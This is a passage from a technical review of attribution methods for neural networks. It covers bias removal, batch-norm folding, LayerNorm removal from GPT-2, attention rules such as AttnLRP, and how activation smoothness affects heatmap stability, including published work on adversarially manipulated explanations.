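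They also ran masking tests on AlexNet. One blurs the pixels with the lowest positive scores first and measures how high the logit stays, so higher results are better. On the bias-free AlexNet, Integrated Gradients with 128 gradient evaluations and Input×Gradient with one both scored 7.38, compared with 3.87 for the plain gradient and 3.81 for random scores. On the regular AlexNet, Integrated Gradients scored 7.57. Scores from different networks are hard to compare in this test, but these results give no evidence that removing biases improved on Integrated Gradients. The benefit was needing only one backward pass, which matters most to developers who compute attributions at every training step.

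Homogeneity also makes attributions stable under changes in contrast. When Hesse and colleagues multiplied every pixel value by a factor below 1, the accuracy of the regular AlexNet fell sharply, but the bias-free version kept its accuracy because all its logits shrank by the same factor. At 30% contrast, the bias-free network's heatmap for a picture of a camera kept the same pattern, while the regular network's changed visibly. The bias-free network does become less confident as contrast falls. In a bias-free two-class network with logits of 4 and 0, reducing the contrast to 30% would lower the probability of the first class from 98% to 77%.

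### Keeping the biases and scoring them

Srinivas and Fleuret keep the biases and give each one a score of its own. If the input and all the biases of a ReLU network grow by the same factor, the output grows by that factor too. The biases can therefore play the part of extra inputs in the homogeneity argument, which gives

F(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂F/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂F/∂b_j

In the opening example this is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. The full list of scores adds up to the output. The gradient and the bias scores are also constant on the affine piece containing the input, so together they avoid the conflict that Srinivas and Fleuret proved for attributions with one score per feature.

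The scores for the biases are hard to assign to input features. In the example, the −2 clearly belongs with x₁, and adding it to that feature's score gives the correct (1, 2). In a deep network, a bias usually belongs to a unit that combines many pixels, and there is no rule for dividing its score among them.

Srinivas and Fleuret's heatmap method, FullGrad, uses the position of the unit instead. A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position of a feature map, so the scores for that bias form a small grid. FullGrad takes the absolute values in each grid and in the Input×Gradient map, rescales each to lie between 0 and 1, enlarges the grids to the size of the image, and adds them all to the map. Because of this processing, the heatmap's values don't sum to the network's output, although the original scores do.

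In a deletion test on VGG-16 that blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels first, the output changed less with FullGrad than with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and two other gradient methods. FullGrad also did best in a ROAR test on small images. Both tests have the weaknesses of deletion and retraining described earlier. FullGrad's use of absolute values also hides evidence against a class. A version that kept the signs did better when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels.

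### A ResNet-50 whose biases faded away

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, asked whether the missing bias scores matter. The first experiment set the biases of more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers to zero. This ruined most of them, and every ruined network used batch normalization. Of the six networks without batch normalization, only one lost more than 1% of accuracy. Removing the biases mainly multiplied these six networks' outputs by a factor below 1, which lowers confidence but doesn't change the order of the classes.

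Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from a ResNet-50 by gradually shrinking them in 200 steps, including the averages and offsets in batch normalization. After each step, the network was trained to reproduce the outputs of the original. It recovered more than 99% of its performance after some further training with the biases at zero. A developer can thus remove biases from an existing network without training a new one from scratch.

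For a photograph of a gazelle, the original network's logit was 18.3, but multiplying each layer's activations by their derivatives and adding up the results gave very different totals, many of them negative. In the zero-bias network, every layer's total equalled its logit of 20.2, as the theory predicts.

However, completeness did not improve the best heatmaps. Grabska-Barwińska removed pixels, starting with the least important, until the network's answer changed, and compared the number removed with the number for heatmaps taken from other images. These heatmaps have similar textures but mark the wrong places. Without biases, signed attributions computed from many of the middle layers became more accurate. Attributions from the two layers nearest the output, which already gave the best heatmaps, did not improve, and attributions to the pixels themselves hardly changed. Grabska-Barwińska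 concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

FullGrad may perform well because it combines many layers rather than because it accounts for the biases. In the same study, VGG-16 heatmaps made from activations were more accurate than those made from biases at every layer, and adding up the activation maps of just the top three layers beat a slightly modified FullGrad.

### The effect on IDSDS

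The later benchmark by Hesse and colleagues provides more support for removing biases. Removing batch normalization from a standard ResNet-50 raised the IDSDS of every attribution method they examined, and then removing the remaining biases raised it further for almost all methods. VGG-16 showed the same pattern. They published these comparisons as plots and emphasised the direction of the changes, so it is clearer that the IDSDS improved than by how much.

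The homogeneity proof explains only part of this. It implies that Input×Gradient should perform as well as Integrated Gradients, but it doesn't apply to methods that use neither, and most of the methods improved. One possible reason is that a network without bias terms computes a simpler function, which a single score per patch describes better. The bias-free ResNet-50 was also less accurate, and less accurate networks tended to have a higher IDSDS across the benchmark.

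The disagreement with Grabska-Barwińska may come from differences between the tests. Unlike IDSDS, the 2020 test deleted individual pixels from a network that hadn't learned to handle missing parts, and its main results used absolute values. The networks also differed, since the 2020 zero-bias ResNet-50 kept the scaling part of batch normalization. IDSDS is the better-controlled test, so removing biases probably helps somewhat, at least for signed attributions in image classifiers. Nobody has run both tests on the same pair of networks.

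### Bias-free denoisers

In image denoising, removing biases improved performance at noise levels outside the training range. A denoiser turns a noisy image y into a clean one, so its ReLU formula is f(y) = A(y)y + b(y), where b(y) is also an image. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* that b(y) stayed small at the noise levels used in training but grew sharply at higher ones, where the denoiser failed. They removed every additive constant from four kinds of network, and the bias-free versions worked far outside their training range. One trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, still cleaned up an image whose noise had a standard deviation of 90.

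These networks also give an exact attribution for every output pixel, because each one is a weighted sum of the noisy input pixels, with weights given by one row of A(y). When Mohan and colleagues plotted these rows, they saw that the weights averaged nearby pixels, over a wider area as the noise increased, without crossing the edges of objects. Engineers used to design filters with these properties by hand, so the attribution helps explain how the network works as well as which input pixels it uses.

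*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) confirms that the property is practical but easy to lose. Its network has 0.82 million parameters and was trained on noise of up to about 64 on the same scale. At a noise level of 200, it still raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels. Multiplying the input by various factors multiplied the output by the same factor, with a relative error below 10⁻⁴. Adding a single LayerNorm, a common normalization layer, raised that error to about 0.9. Markou also had to avoid GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because it isn't homogeneous. The study has no matching network with biases, so it doesn't show how removing them affected performance.

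### Limits

A network without biases must output zero for a zero input, so every class gets a logit of zero and the same probability. A bias-free network that used a single logit to estimate the risk of a rare disease from a list of symptoms would give a patient with no symptoms a probability of 50%. Such a network also could not learn to raise an alarm above 38 degrees from body temperature alone, because a homogeneous function of one number can only change slope at zero. It can still compare features with one another, which may be why image networks perform so well without biases.

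A developer can get around this by adding an input feature that always equals 1, but the weight on that feature then acts as a bias. The scores still add up to the output, and the constant feature receives part of the total.

The fast formula also fixes the baseline at zero. A feature with a value of zero therefore always gets a score of zero, even when the network relies on that value. Hesse and colleagues warn that features close to zero can also look less important than they are. Using any other baseline means approximating the integral again. The random-noise baseline had a higher IDSDS, so zero isn't always the best choice.

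Attributions can satisfy completeness and still be unfaithful, even when Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients agree. The function F(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ is homogeneous and needs no biases. At (10, 9, 2) the output is 12, and both methods give (10, 0, 2), which sums to the output. Yet deleting x₁ lowers the output by only 1, because x₂ takes its place, while deleting x₃ lowers it by 2. The scores are also unstable. At (9, 10, 2), the whole score of 10 moves from the first feature to the second. Removing biases keeps each feature's share of the attribution the same when the whole input is scaled up or down, but it doesn't prevent such switches between features.

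### Language models without biases

Many developers of language models have dropped biases. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model with none. Other open-weight models differ mainly in whether they have biases in the projections that compute the queries, keys and values used by attention. Llama and Mistral models have no biases there, according to *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), but Qwen2-7B does. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains that the first Qwen models dropped most other biases but kept these to help the model extrapolate. Qwen3 dropped these too and added a normalization of queries and keys to keep training stable, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

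The change isn't universal. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has biases in the same projections and in its router, which chooses the sub-networks that process each token. Where biases remain, they can be large. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) found that the query bias in a middle layer of Qwen2.5 was on average 2.17 times the size of the part of the query computed from the input.

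Developers who drop biases cite performance and training as their reasons. *m3BERT* (2026), which describes a text encoder, cites earlier findings that biases contribute little and add computation. *ViT-5* (2026) reports that a vision transformer improved noticeably without biases in its query, key and value projections. Removing biases therefore seems to reduce transformers' capability little, if at all.

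Removing biases doesn't make these models homogeneous, mainly because of normalization. Most of them use RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by its root mean square, √(Σx_i²/d) for a vector of d numbers, and multiplies the result by learned weights. Doubling the vector also doubles the divisor, so the result stays the same. A typical block computes x + Attention(RMSNorm(x)). If x doubles, the first term doubles but the second doesn't change, so the sum doesn't double. Gated activations such as SwiGLU aren't homogeneous either. SwiGLU multiplies two terms that both grow with its input, so doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the output.

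*OPEN-1B* has no biases, but it differs greatly from the bias-free ReLU networks. It applies RMSNorm to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token, before the first block. Multiplying one token's embedding by any positive α therefore leaves every logit unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore that constant, the derivative of each logit with respect to α is zero. At α = 1, this derivative is the sum of x_i · ∂F/∂x_i over the token's embedding, which is the token's total Input×Gradient score. Every token therefore gets a total score of zero, even though the model clearly uses its input.

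## Normalization layers and attention

Normalization layers rescale a network's activations to keep training stable. Most convolutional networks use batch normalization, which applies the same scaling to every input after training. Transformers use LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which compute a new scaling for each input. A developer can merge a fixed scaling into the neighbouring layer, but a scaling that depends on the input changes what gradients measure.

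### Folding batch normalization

For each channel z (one feature map), batch normalization computes

BN(z) = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over the current batch of images, and the network learns γ and β. After training, the layer uses stored averages for μ and σ, so all four numbers are constants. With μ = 4, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer turns z into z/2 − 2. The −2 is a hidden bias of the kind described earlier, even though β is zero.

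A convolution with weights W and bias b, followed by batch normalization, computes the same function as a single convolution with weights (γ/σ)W and bias (γ/σ)(b − μ) + β. Merging the two layers is called folding. Because folding leaves the network's function unchanged, it does not affect gradients, Integrated Gradients or perturbation methods.

Folding a normalization layer into the next layer can change LRP scores, because LRP works layer by layer. Suppose the normalization layer subtracts the training averages of two features, 2 and 0, and the next layer adds the results. For x = (3, 2), the output is 1 + 2 = 3. Each value in the normalization layer has one input and one output, so LRP passes its score through unchanged, and the features get (1, 2). After folding, a single layer computes x₁ + x₂ − 2. The basic LRP rule assigns nothing to the bias and divides the 3 in the ratio 3:2, so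 the features get (1.8, 1.2) and their ranking flips. Input×Gradient gives (3, 2) both before and after folding. For LRP, folding changes the baseline from each feature's training average to zero.

The effect of folding depends on the order of the layers. If the convolution comes before the normalization, as in VGG and ResNet, the scale γ/σ cancels out of the basic LRP rule, so folding does not change its results. Folding can still change the results of LRP variants that favour positive contributions, because a negative γ reverses the sign of every weight in the channel.

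### What canonization gains

Canonization means rewriting a network into an equivalent form before computing attributions. In *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) folded batch normalization in small networks and compared the heatmaps with those from LRP that skipped the normalization layers. Judging only by eye, they found the folded versions better for convolutional networks. For fully connected networks with batch normalization, the heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image with or without folding.

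*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Its faithfulness test blurs regions of the image, starting with the highest-scoring, and averages the fall in the output. Its localisation test uses boxes drawn around the objects. Of the two LRP variants in the table, α2β1 gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones, and ε+ ignores negative contributions in convolutional layers.

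| Network and LRP variant | Faithfulness, original | Folded | Localisation, original | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, α2β1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16, ε+ | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18, α2β1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18, ε+ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0, α2β1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ε+ | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
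| DenseNet-121, α2β1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet-121, ε+ | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The network computes the same function before and after folding, so calibration can't distort these comparisons, although the blurred images are still unfamiliar to the network. Folding usually improved localisation. It clearly improved faithfulness only for DenseNet-121, didn't change it for ResNet-18, and reduced it in one of the EfficientNet settings. It also made DenseNet's attributions much more stable. With ε+, their average sensitivity to small changes in the image fell from 0.63 to 0.19.

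DenseNet is the only one of the four networks that normalizes before the convolution, which may explain why it gained the most. A ReLU sits between the two layers, so Pahde and colleagues first had to swap it with the normalization. To keep the function the same, they moved the ReLU's threshold from zero to the value that the normalization maps to zero.

### Training without batch normalization

Hesse and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained without batch normalization. Its IDSDS was higher than the standard network's for every attribution method they examined (reported in the previous section), while its top-1 accuracy was 75.81%, compared with 76.12%.

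If Hesse and colleagues had folded the normalization layers of their standard network after fine-tuning, its gradient and perturbation attributions would have stayed the same, and so would their IDSDS. The presence of the layers in the finished network therefore can't explain the lower scores. The network trained without them must have learned a different function, one that a single score per patch describes better.

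Hesse and colleagues do not settle why removing batch normalization helps, but they suggest that doing so removes some of the biases or that normalization itself does harm. Initialization, the choice of starting weights, could also explain the improvement. Deep residual networks are hard to train without normalization, so the network without it uses Fixup (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019), which shrinks the starting weights in the branches that run alongside the skip connections. The comparison therefore changes both the normalization layers and the initialization, and separating their effects would require a network that combines Fixup with batch normalization.

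The results for VGG-16 make it less likely that Fixup explains the whole difference in IDSDS. VGG-16 has no skip connections and predates batch normalization, so it doesn't need Fixup. Almost all methods still had a higher IDSDS on the version without batch normalization.

Accuracy is another confound, since less accurate networks tended to have a higher IDSDS. The two networks originally differed by only 0.31 points, but IDSDS was measured on fine-tuned copies. Fine-tuning raised the standard network to 76.92% and lowered the one without batch normalization to 75.14%, which widened the gap to 1.8 points. The improvement in attributions is consistent across methods, but it remains unclear how much of it is due to batch normalization itself.

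### Dividing by a quantity computed from the input

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Developers can fold the subtraction, scale and shift into neighbouring layers, but they can't fold the division, because the divisor depends on the input.

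The function f(x) = w·x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, shows what the division does to attributions. It is RMSNorm followed by a linear layer, apart from a constant factor. With w = (1, 1) and x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the output is 7/5 = 1.4. The gradient is

∂f/∂x_i = w_i/‖x‖ − (w·x)·x_i/‖x‖³

which gives 0.2 − 0.168 = 0.032 for the first feature and 0.2 − 0.224 = −0.024 for the second. Multiplying by the features gives (0.096, −0.096), which sums to zero.

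As with the token scores in *OPEN-1B*, the scores always sum to zero because doubling x leaves the output unchanged. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes. The output is highest when the two features are equal, so raising the larger one lowers the output. But scores that always sum to zero can't explain where the 1.4 came from.

Holding the divisor fixed at 5 turns the function into x₁/5 + x₂/5, and Input×Gradient then gives (0.6, 0.8), which sums to 1.4. The table compares this approach with two others. For Integrated Gradients, the divisor is √(‖x‖² + ε), where ε = 10⁻⁶ represents the tiny constant in real normalization layers.

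| Scores at x = (3, 4) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.096 | −0.096 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient, divisor held fixed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.39 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Drop in output after deletion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness but assigns almost no attribution to the larger feature. The gradients near the zero baseline are very large, and their size depends on ε. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ changes the scores to (1.28, 0.12) but barely changes the output at x.

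Holding the divisor fixed at 5 gives more sensible scores (0.6, 0.8), but they don't match the effect of deletion either. They are the drops that would occur if the divisor didn't change, but deleting a feature also shrinks the divisor, which makes up for part of the loss.

### Holding divisors and attention weights fixed

Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, extended LRP to an older kind of layer that divides by a quantity computed from its input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that when Input×Gradient scores pass backwards through LayerNorm, their total shrinks to the fraction ε/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is the small constant that LayerNorm adds to it. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth remains. Skip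 connections carry scores around the normalization layers, so the total need not vanish in a whole transformer, but the scores still don't add up to the output. For a transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the sum of the scores tended to fall as the output rose.

Attention causes a similar problem. An attention head computes a new vector for each token j as a weighted sum over tokens, y_j = Σ_i p_ij·v_i, where the value vector v_i is computed from token i. To get the attention weights p_ij, the head compares a query vector for token j with a key vector for each token i, then applies softmax, which makes the weights for each j positive and scales them to add up to 1. A token can therefore influence the result through both its value and the weights. Ali and colleagues showed that in general Input×Gradient doesn't preserve the total here either.

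One method treats both the LayerNorm divisors and the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient. This takes one extra command per layer in code, doesn't change the forward pass, and makes the gradient no slower to compute. The method is equivalent to using the basic LRP rule in these layers.

Ali and colleagues tested faithfulness by starting from an empty input, adding tokens or other parts in order of their scores, and averaging the probability of the correct class. Over nine datasets of text, digits and molecules, ordinary Input×Gradient averaged 0.728. Fixing only the attention weights raised this to 0.737, fixing only the normalization layers' divisors raised it to 0.777, and fixing both raised it to 0.783, so most of the improvement came from the normalization layers.

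### AttnLRP and the dispute over attention

Fixing the attention weights has the same drawback as Golden's matrices: a token gets no credit for directing attention elsewhere. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore pass part of the score back through the weights. They keep the fixed divisor for LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and prove that it follows from approximating the layer around an input of zero. For attention they use two new rules:

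1. When an attention weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the product's score.
2. The weights' scores go back through the softmax. If z_i is an input to the softmax, s_i its output and R_i the score of that output, the input gets z_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j).

The method then divides the resulting scores for the softmax inputs equally between queries and keys. The softmax step doesn't preserve the total score. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because softmax gives equal nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, an effect they compare to a bias.

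Faithfulness was measured as the area between two curves, one from deleting the most important parts of the input first and the other from deleting the least important parts first. For Mixtral, a language model that sends tokens to different sub-networks called experts, the test was how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a passage.

| Method | ViT-B/16, photographs | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found |
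|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention weights and divisors fixed | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

AttnLRP leads in every column, but its lead on the vision transformer has little to do with how it handles attention. For that model, Achtibat and colleagues also used an LRP variant that favours positive contributions in linear layers, to reduce noise. When they added the same variant to the method with fixed attention weights, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, nearly matching AttnLRP. The Mixtral test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it assumes that the model relied on the answer itself rather than the surrounding words.

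The later paper *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) partly contradicts these results. It correlates attribution scores with the drop in the logit when one token at a time is removed from the input of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with attention weights fixed and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

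The ranking also depends on the test. When You et al. deleted many tokens one after another, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79) and worse on the long ones (6.36 against 6.75). In the single-token test, fixing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. suspect the softmax rule, which relies on a linear approximation. If several softmax inputs are large and similar, the weights look flat and the approximation misses the large effect of removing one of them.

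They also showed that the rule for products violates implementation invariance. Take f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, splitting each product equally gives scores of (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the scores are (12, 6, 6). Setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases. AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79 between two attention networks without softmax that computed the same function in a different order. You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as one unit, just as folding merges batch normalization with a convolution, but they haven't tested this.

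Holding the normalization divisor fixed has become standard, but more recent methods still differ in how they treat the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) holds the weights fixed and assigns scores only through the values. *HiLRP* (2026) splits the score of each product equally between its factors but holds the divisors in softmax and LayerNorm fixed. *Revisiting LRP* instead objects that earlier rules assign no score to the encoding of each token's position and so lose part of the total.

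### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

A developer can remove the division from the model instead of adapting the attribution method. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this with the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each LayerNorm kept its other operations but divided by a constant, the average standard deviation over a sample of text. Heimersheim replaced the divisors one at a time, with some further training after each step, because replacing them all at once ruined the model. This worked and took about two hours on one GPU.

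Removing LayerNorm increased the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss was 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a copy that had the same further training but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection of texts, it was 2.900 compared with 2.850. A difference of 0.05 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 5% lower. Heimersheim estimated that this is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, and doesn't expect developers of commercial models to accept such a drop in performance. On a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, accuracy fell from 30.0% to 29.5%, but guessing gets 25%, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

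In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They also compared each model with a copy that had the same amount of further training. For the second pair of columns, they removed Pile texts containing tokens that were missing from the web text used for training.

| Model | Web text, with LayerNorm | Without | Filtered Pile, with LayerNorm | Without |
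|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The gap doesn't grow with model size, but longer training didn't close it. The largest model without LayerNorm also became unreliable on unusual text. Its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, compared with 2.47 for the copy with LayerNorm. Its median loss was only 1.09, so the high average came from a few sequences with extremely confident wrong predictions.

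Baroni and colleagues then tested two methods that score the network's internal components instead of its input features. Direct logit attribution estimates how much an attention head adds directly to a logit, holding the divisor of the final LayerNorm fixed. They compared this estimate with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output and recomputing the divisor. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

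The zero is a mathematical necessity, because without the division the logits depend linearly on what each head adds. The 49% is more informative because it measures the error from holding a single divisor fixed in a real language model. Methods that hold every divisor fixed when attributing outputs to input tokens may produce similar errors.

The other method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate what would happen if an internal activation were replaced with its value from a different text. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors, but Baroni and colleagues found no significant improvement after removing it. GPT-2's attention and activation functions, which are still nonlinear, may account for most of the error.

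Other developers have trained transformers without normalization from the start. Baroni and colleagues mention small experimental language models by Nabeshima (2024), but expect that approach to work only at small scale. They also discuss Dynamic Tanh (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which replaces each normalization layer with tanh(αx), applied to every number separately. Here α is learned, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. This removes the shared divisor, so one feature no longer changes the scaling of all the others. But the gradient of tanh is close to zero where the curve levels off, so Input×Gradient could again score features that matter near zero.

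## Activation functions, depth and width

ReLU can make an attribution jump even when the input and output hardly change. One example is the single-unit network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At (1, −0.99) the unit outputs 0.01, and Input×Gradient gives the features scores of 1 and −0.99. At (1, −1.01) the unit is off, so the output and both scores are 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores at both points, because the unit has no bias.

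The jump comes from the kink in ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly from 0 to 1 at zero. Softplus is a smooth version:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

As β increases, the curve bends more sharply and approaches ReLU. With β = 1, Input×Gradient gives about (0.50, −0.50) at both points.

### How curvature limits changes in the gradient

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on such changes for a single unit f(x) = H(w·x), where H is the activation function and w holds the weights. The gradient is H′(w·x)·w. Suppose the input moves a distance d, from x to x′:

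1. The gradient changes by |H′(w·x′) − H′(w·x)| · ‖w‖.
2. If M is the largest absolute value of H″, the slope H′ changes by at most M · |w·x′ − w·x|.
3. The value w·x changes by at most ‖w‖ · d.

Together, these steps give

‖change in gradient‖ ≤ M · ‖w‖² · d

For softplus, the second derivative is βs(1 − s), where s is the slope. This derivative is largest at s = ½, so M = β/4. GELU, which is common in transformers, computes z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its second derivative is (2 − z²)·φ(z), where φ is the normal density, and peaks at about 0.8 when z = 0. ReLU has no finite M because its slope jumps.

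If the weight vector has length 5 and the input moves by 0.01, the gradient can change by at most about 0.06 with softplus at β = 1 and about 0.2 with GELU. With ReLU, it can change by 5, the full length of the weight vector, however little the input moves.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to networks with many layers, where it depends on M and on products of the layers' weight norms. If every layer has a norm of 2 and the activation's slope never exceeds 1, each extra layer roughly quadruples the bound. The bound is therefore too loose to predict how stable a deep network's attributions will be, but it shows two things a developer can change: the smoothness of the activation and the size of the weights.

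### Attributions that an attacker can choose

Curvature became a practical concern when Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker could make a heatmap look like almost anything. They altered an image x slightly to get a new image x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the attribution, h_target is the heatmap the attacker wants, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly changes in that output are penalised. The search requires the derivative of the attribution. When the attribution is a plain gradient, this derivative is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The search therefore used softplus in place of ReLU, and the altered images were then tested on the original network.

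They attacked six attribution methods on VGG-16, including Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP, with 100 images for each. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals, but their heatmaps closely matched the targets. For example, a picture of a dog got the heatmap of a cat. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. It doesn't change the network, unlike attacks that train a model to give false attributions.

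Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. The inputs that share a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. They prove that in a softplus network, the direction of the gradient changes by at most β times the distance along the surface, times a constant that depends on the weights.

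Their remedy was to replace ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, only when computing the attribution. This restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed attributions were much less successful. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input, typically takes 10 to 50 of each. They proved that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network if the noise has a suitable distribution.

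Replacing ReLU with softplus to smooth a heatmap means explaining a different function from the one that made the prediction. A softplus unit with β = 1 outputs 0.69 when its input is zero, where ReLU outputs 0, and later layers can amplify the difference. The smoothed heatmap is more stable but not necessarily more faithful to the original network.

The evidence on smoothing after training is mixed. In the IDSDS benchmark, SmoothGrad lowered Integrated Gradients' score on ResNet-50 from 0.196 to 0.049, and Input×Gradient's from 0.07 to about zero. On handwritten digits, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) found that a moderate amount of noise made SmoothGrad better at predicting the effects of perturbations. More noise made it worse again, even though the attributions kept getting more stable, so a developer would have to tune the amount of smoothing with a faithfulness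 test rather than by stability alone.

### Training with softplus

Training the network with softplus avoids this mismatch, because the attribution and the prediction then come from the same function. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel value range to each test image, then correlated the new gradient heatmap with the original one. All networks in the table had the same weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training.

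| Activation | Accuracy | Correlation between heatmaps | Size of second derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 88.63% | 0.45 | – |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 88.76% | 0.53 | 59.6 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 86.80% | 0.63 | 28.5 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 85.36% | 0.67 | 16.8 |

Mild smoothing did not reduce accuracy but improved stability only a little. Smoothing at β = 1 improved stability more but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Stronger weight decay did almost as well without changing the activation. A ReLU network with ten times the weight decay reached a correlation of 0.62 at 86.10% accuracy. Combining softplus at β = 10 with weight decay and a penalty on curvature raised the correlation for plain gradients to 0.73, compared with 0.32 for a ReLU network with none of these measures. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82. For LRP,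 which was already stable, it rose from 0.91 to 0.98.

The curvature depends on the weights as well as on β. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10, dividing the last layer's by 10 and adjusting the biases makes a network with β = 1 behave exactly like one with β = 10. Training could undo the smoothing this way, but it didn't in these experiments. Weight norms stayed about the same, and reducing β tenfold did reduce the second derivatives, though only about threefold.

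These experiments used random noise, which is a weaker test than a deliberate attack, and they measured stability rather than faithfulness. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) partly address faithfulness in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks on three image datasets with versions of ReLU smoothed to different degrees, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. On average, smoother activations produced gradient heatmaps with less fine-grained noise. Methods such as SmoothGrad then had less noise to remove, so their heatmaps differed less from the network's own gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this difference by how much fine detail each heatmap contains. Two heatmaps that mark different objects could be equally detailed, so the measure covers only part of faithfulness.

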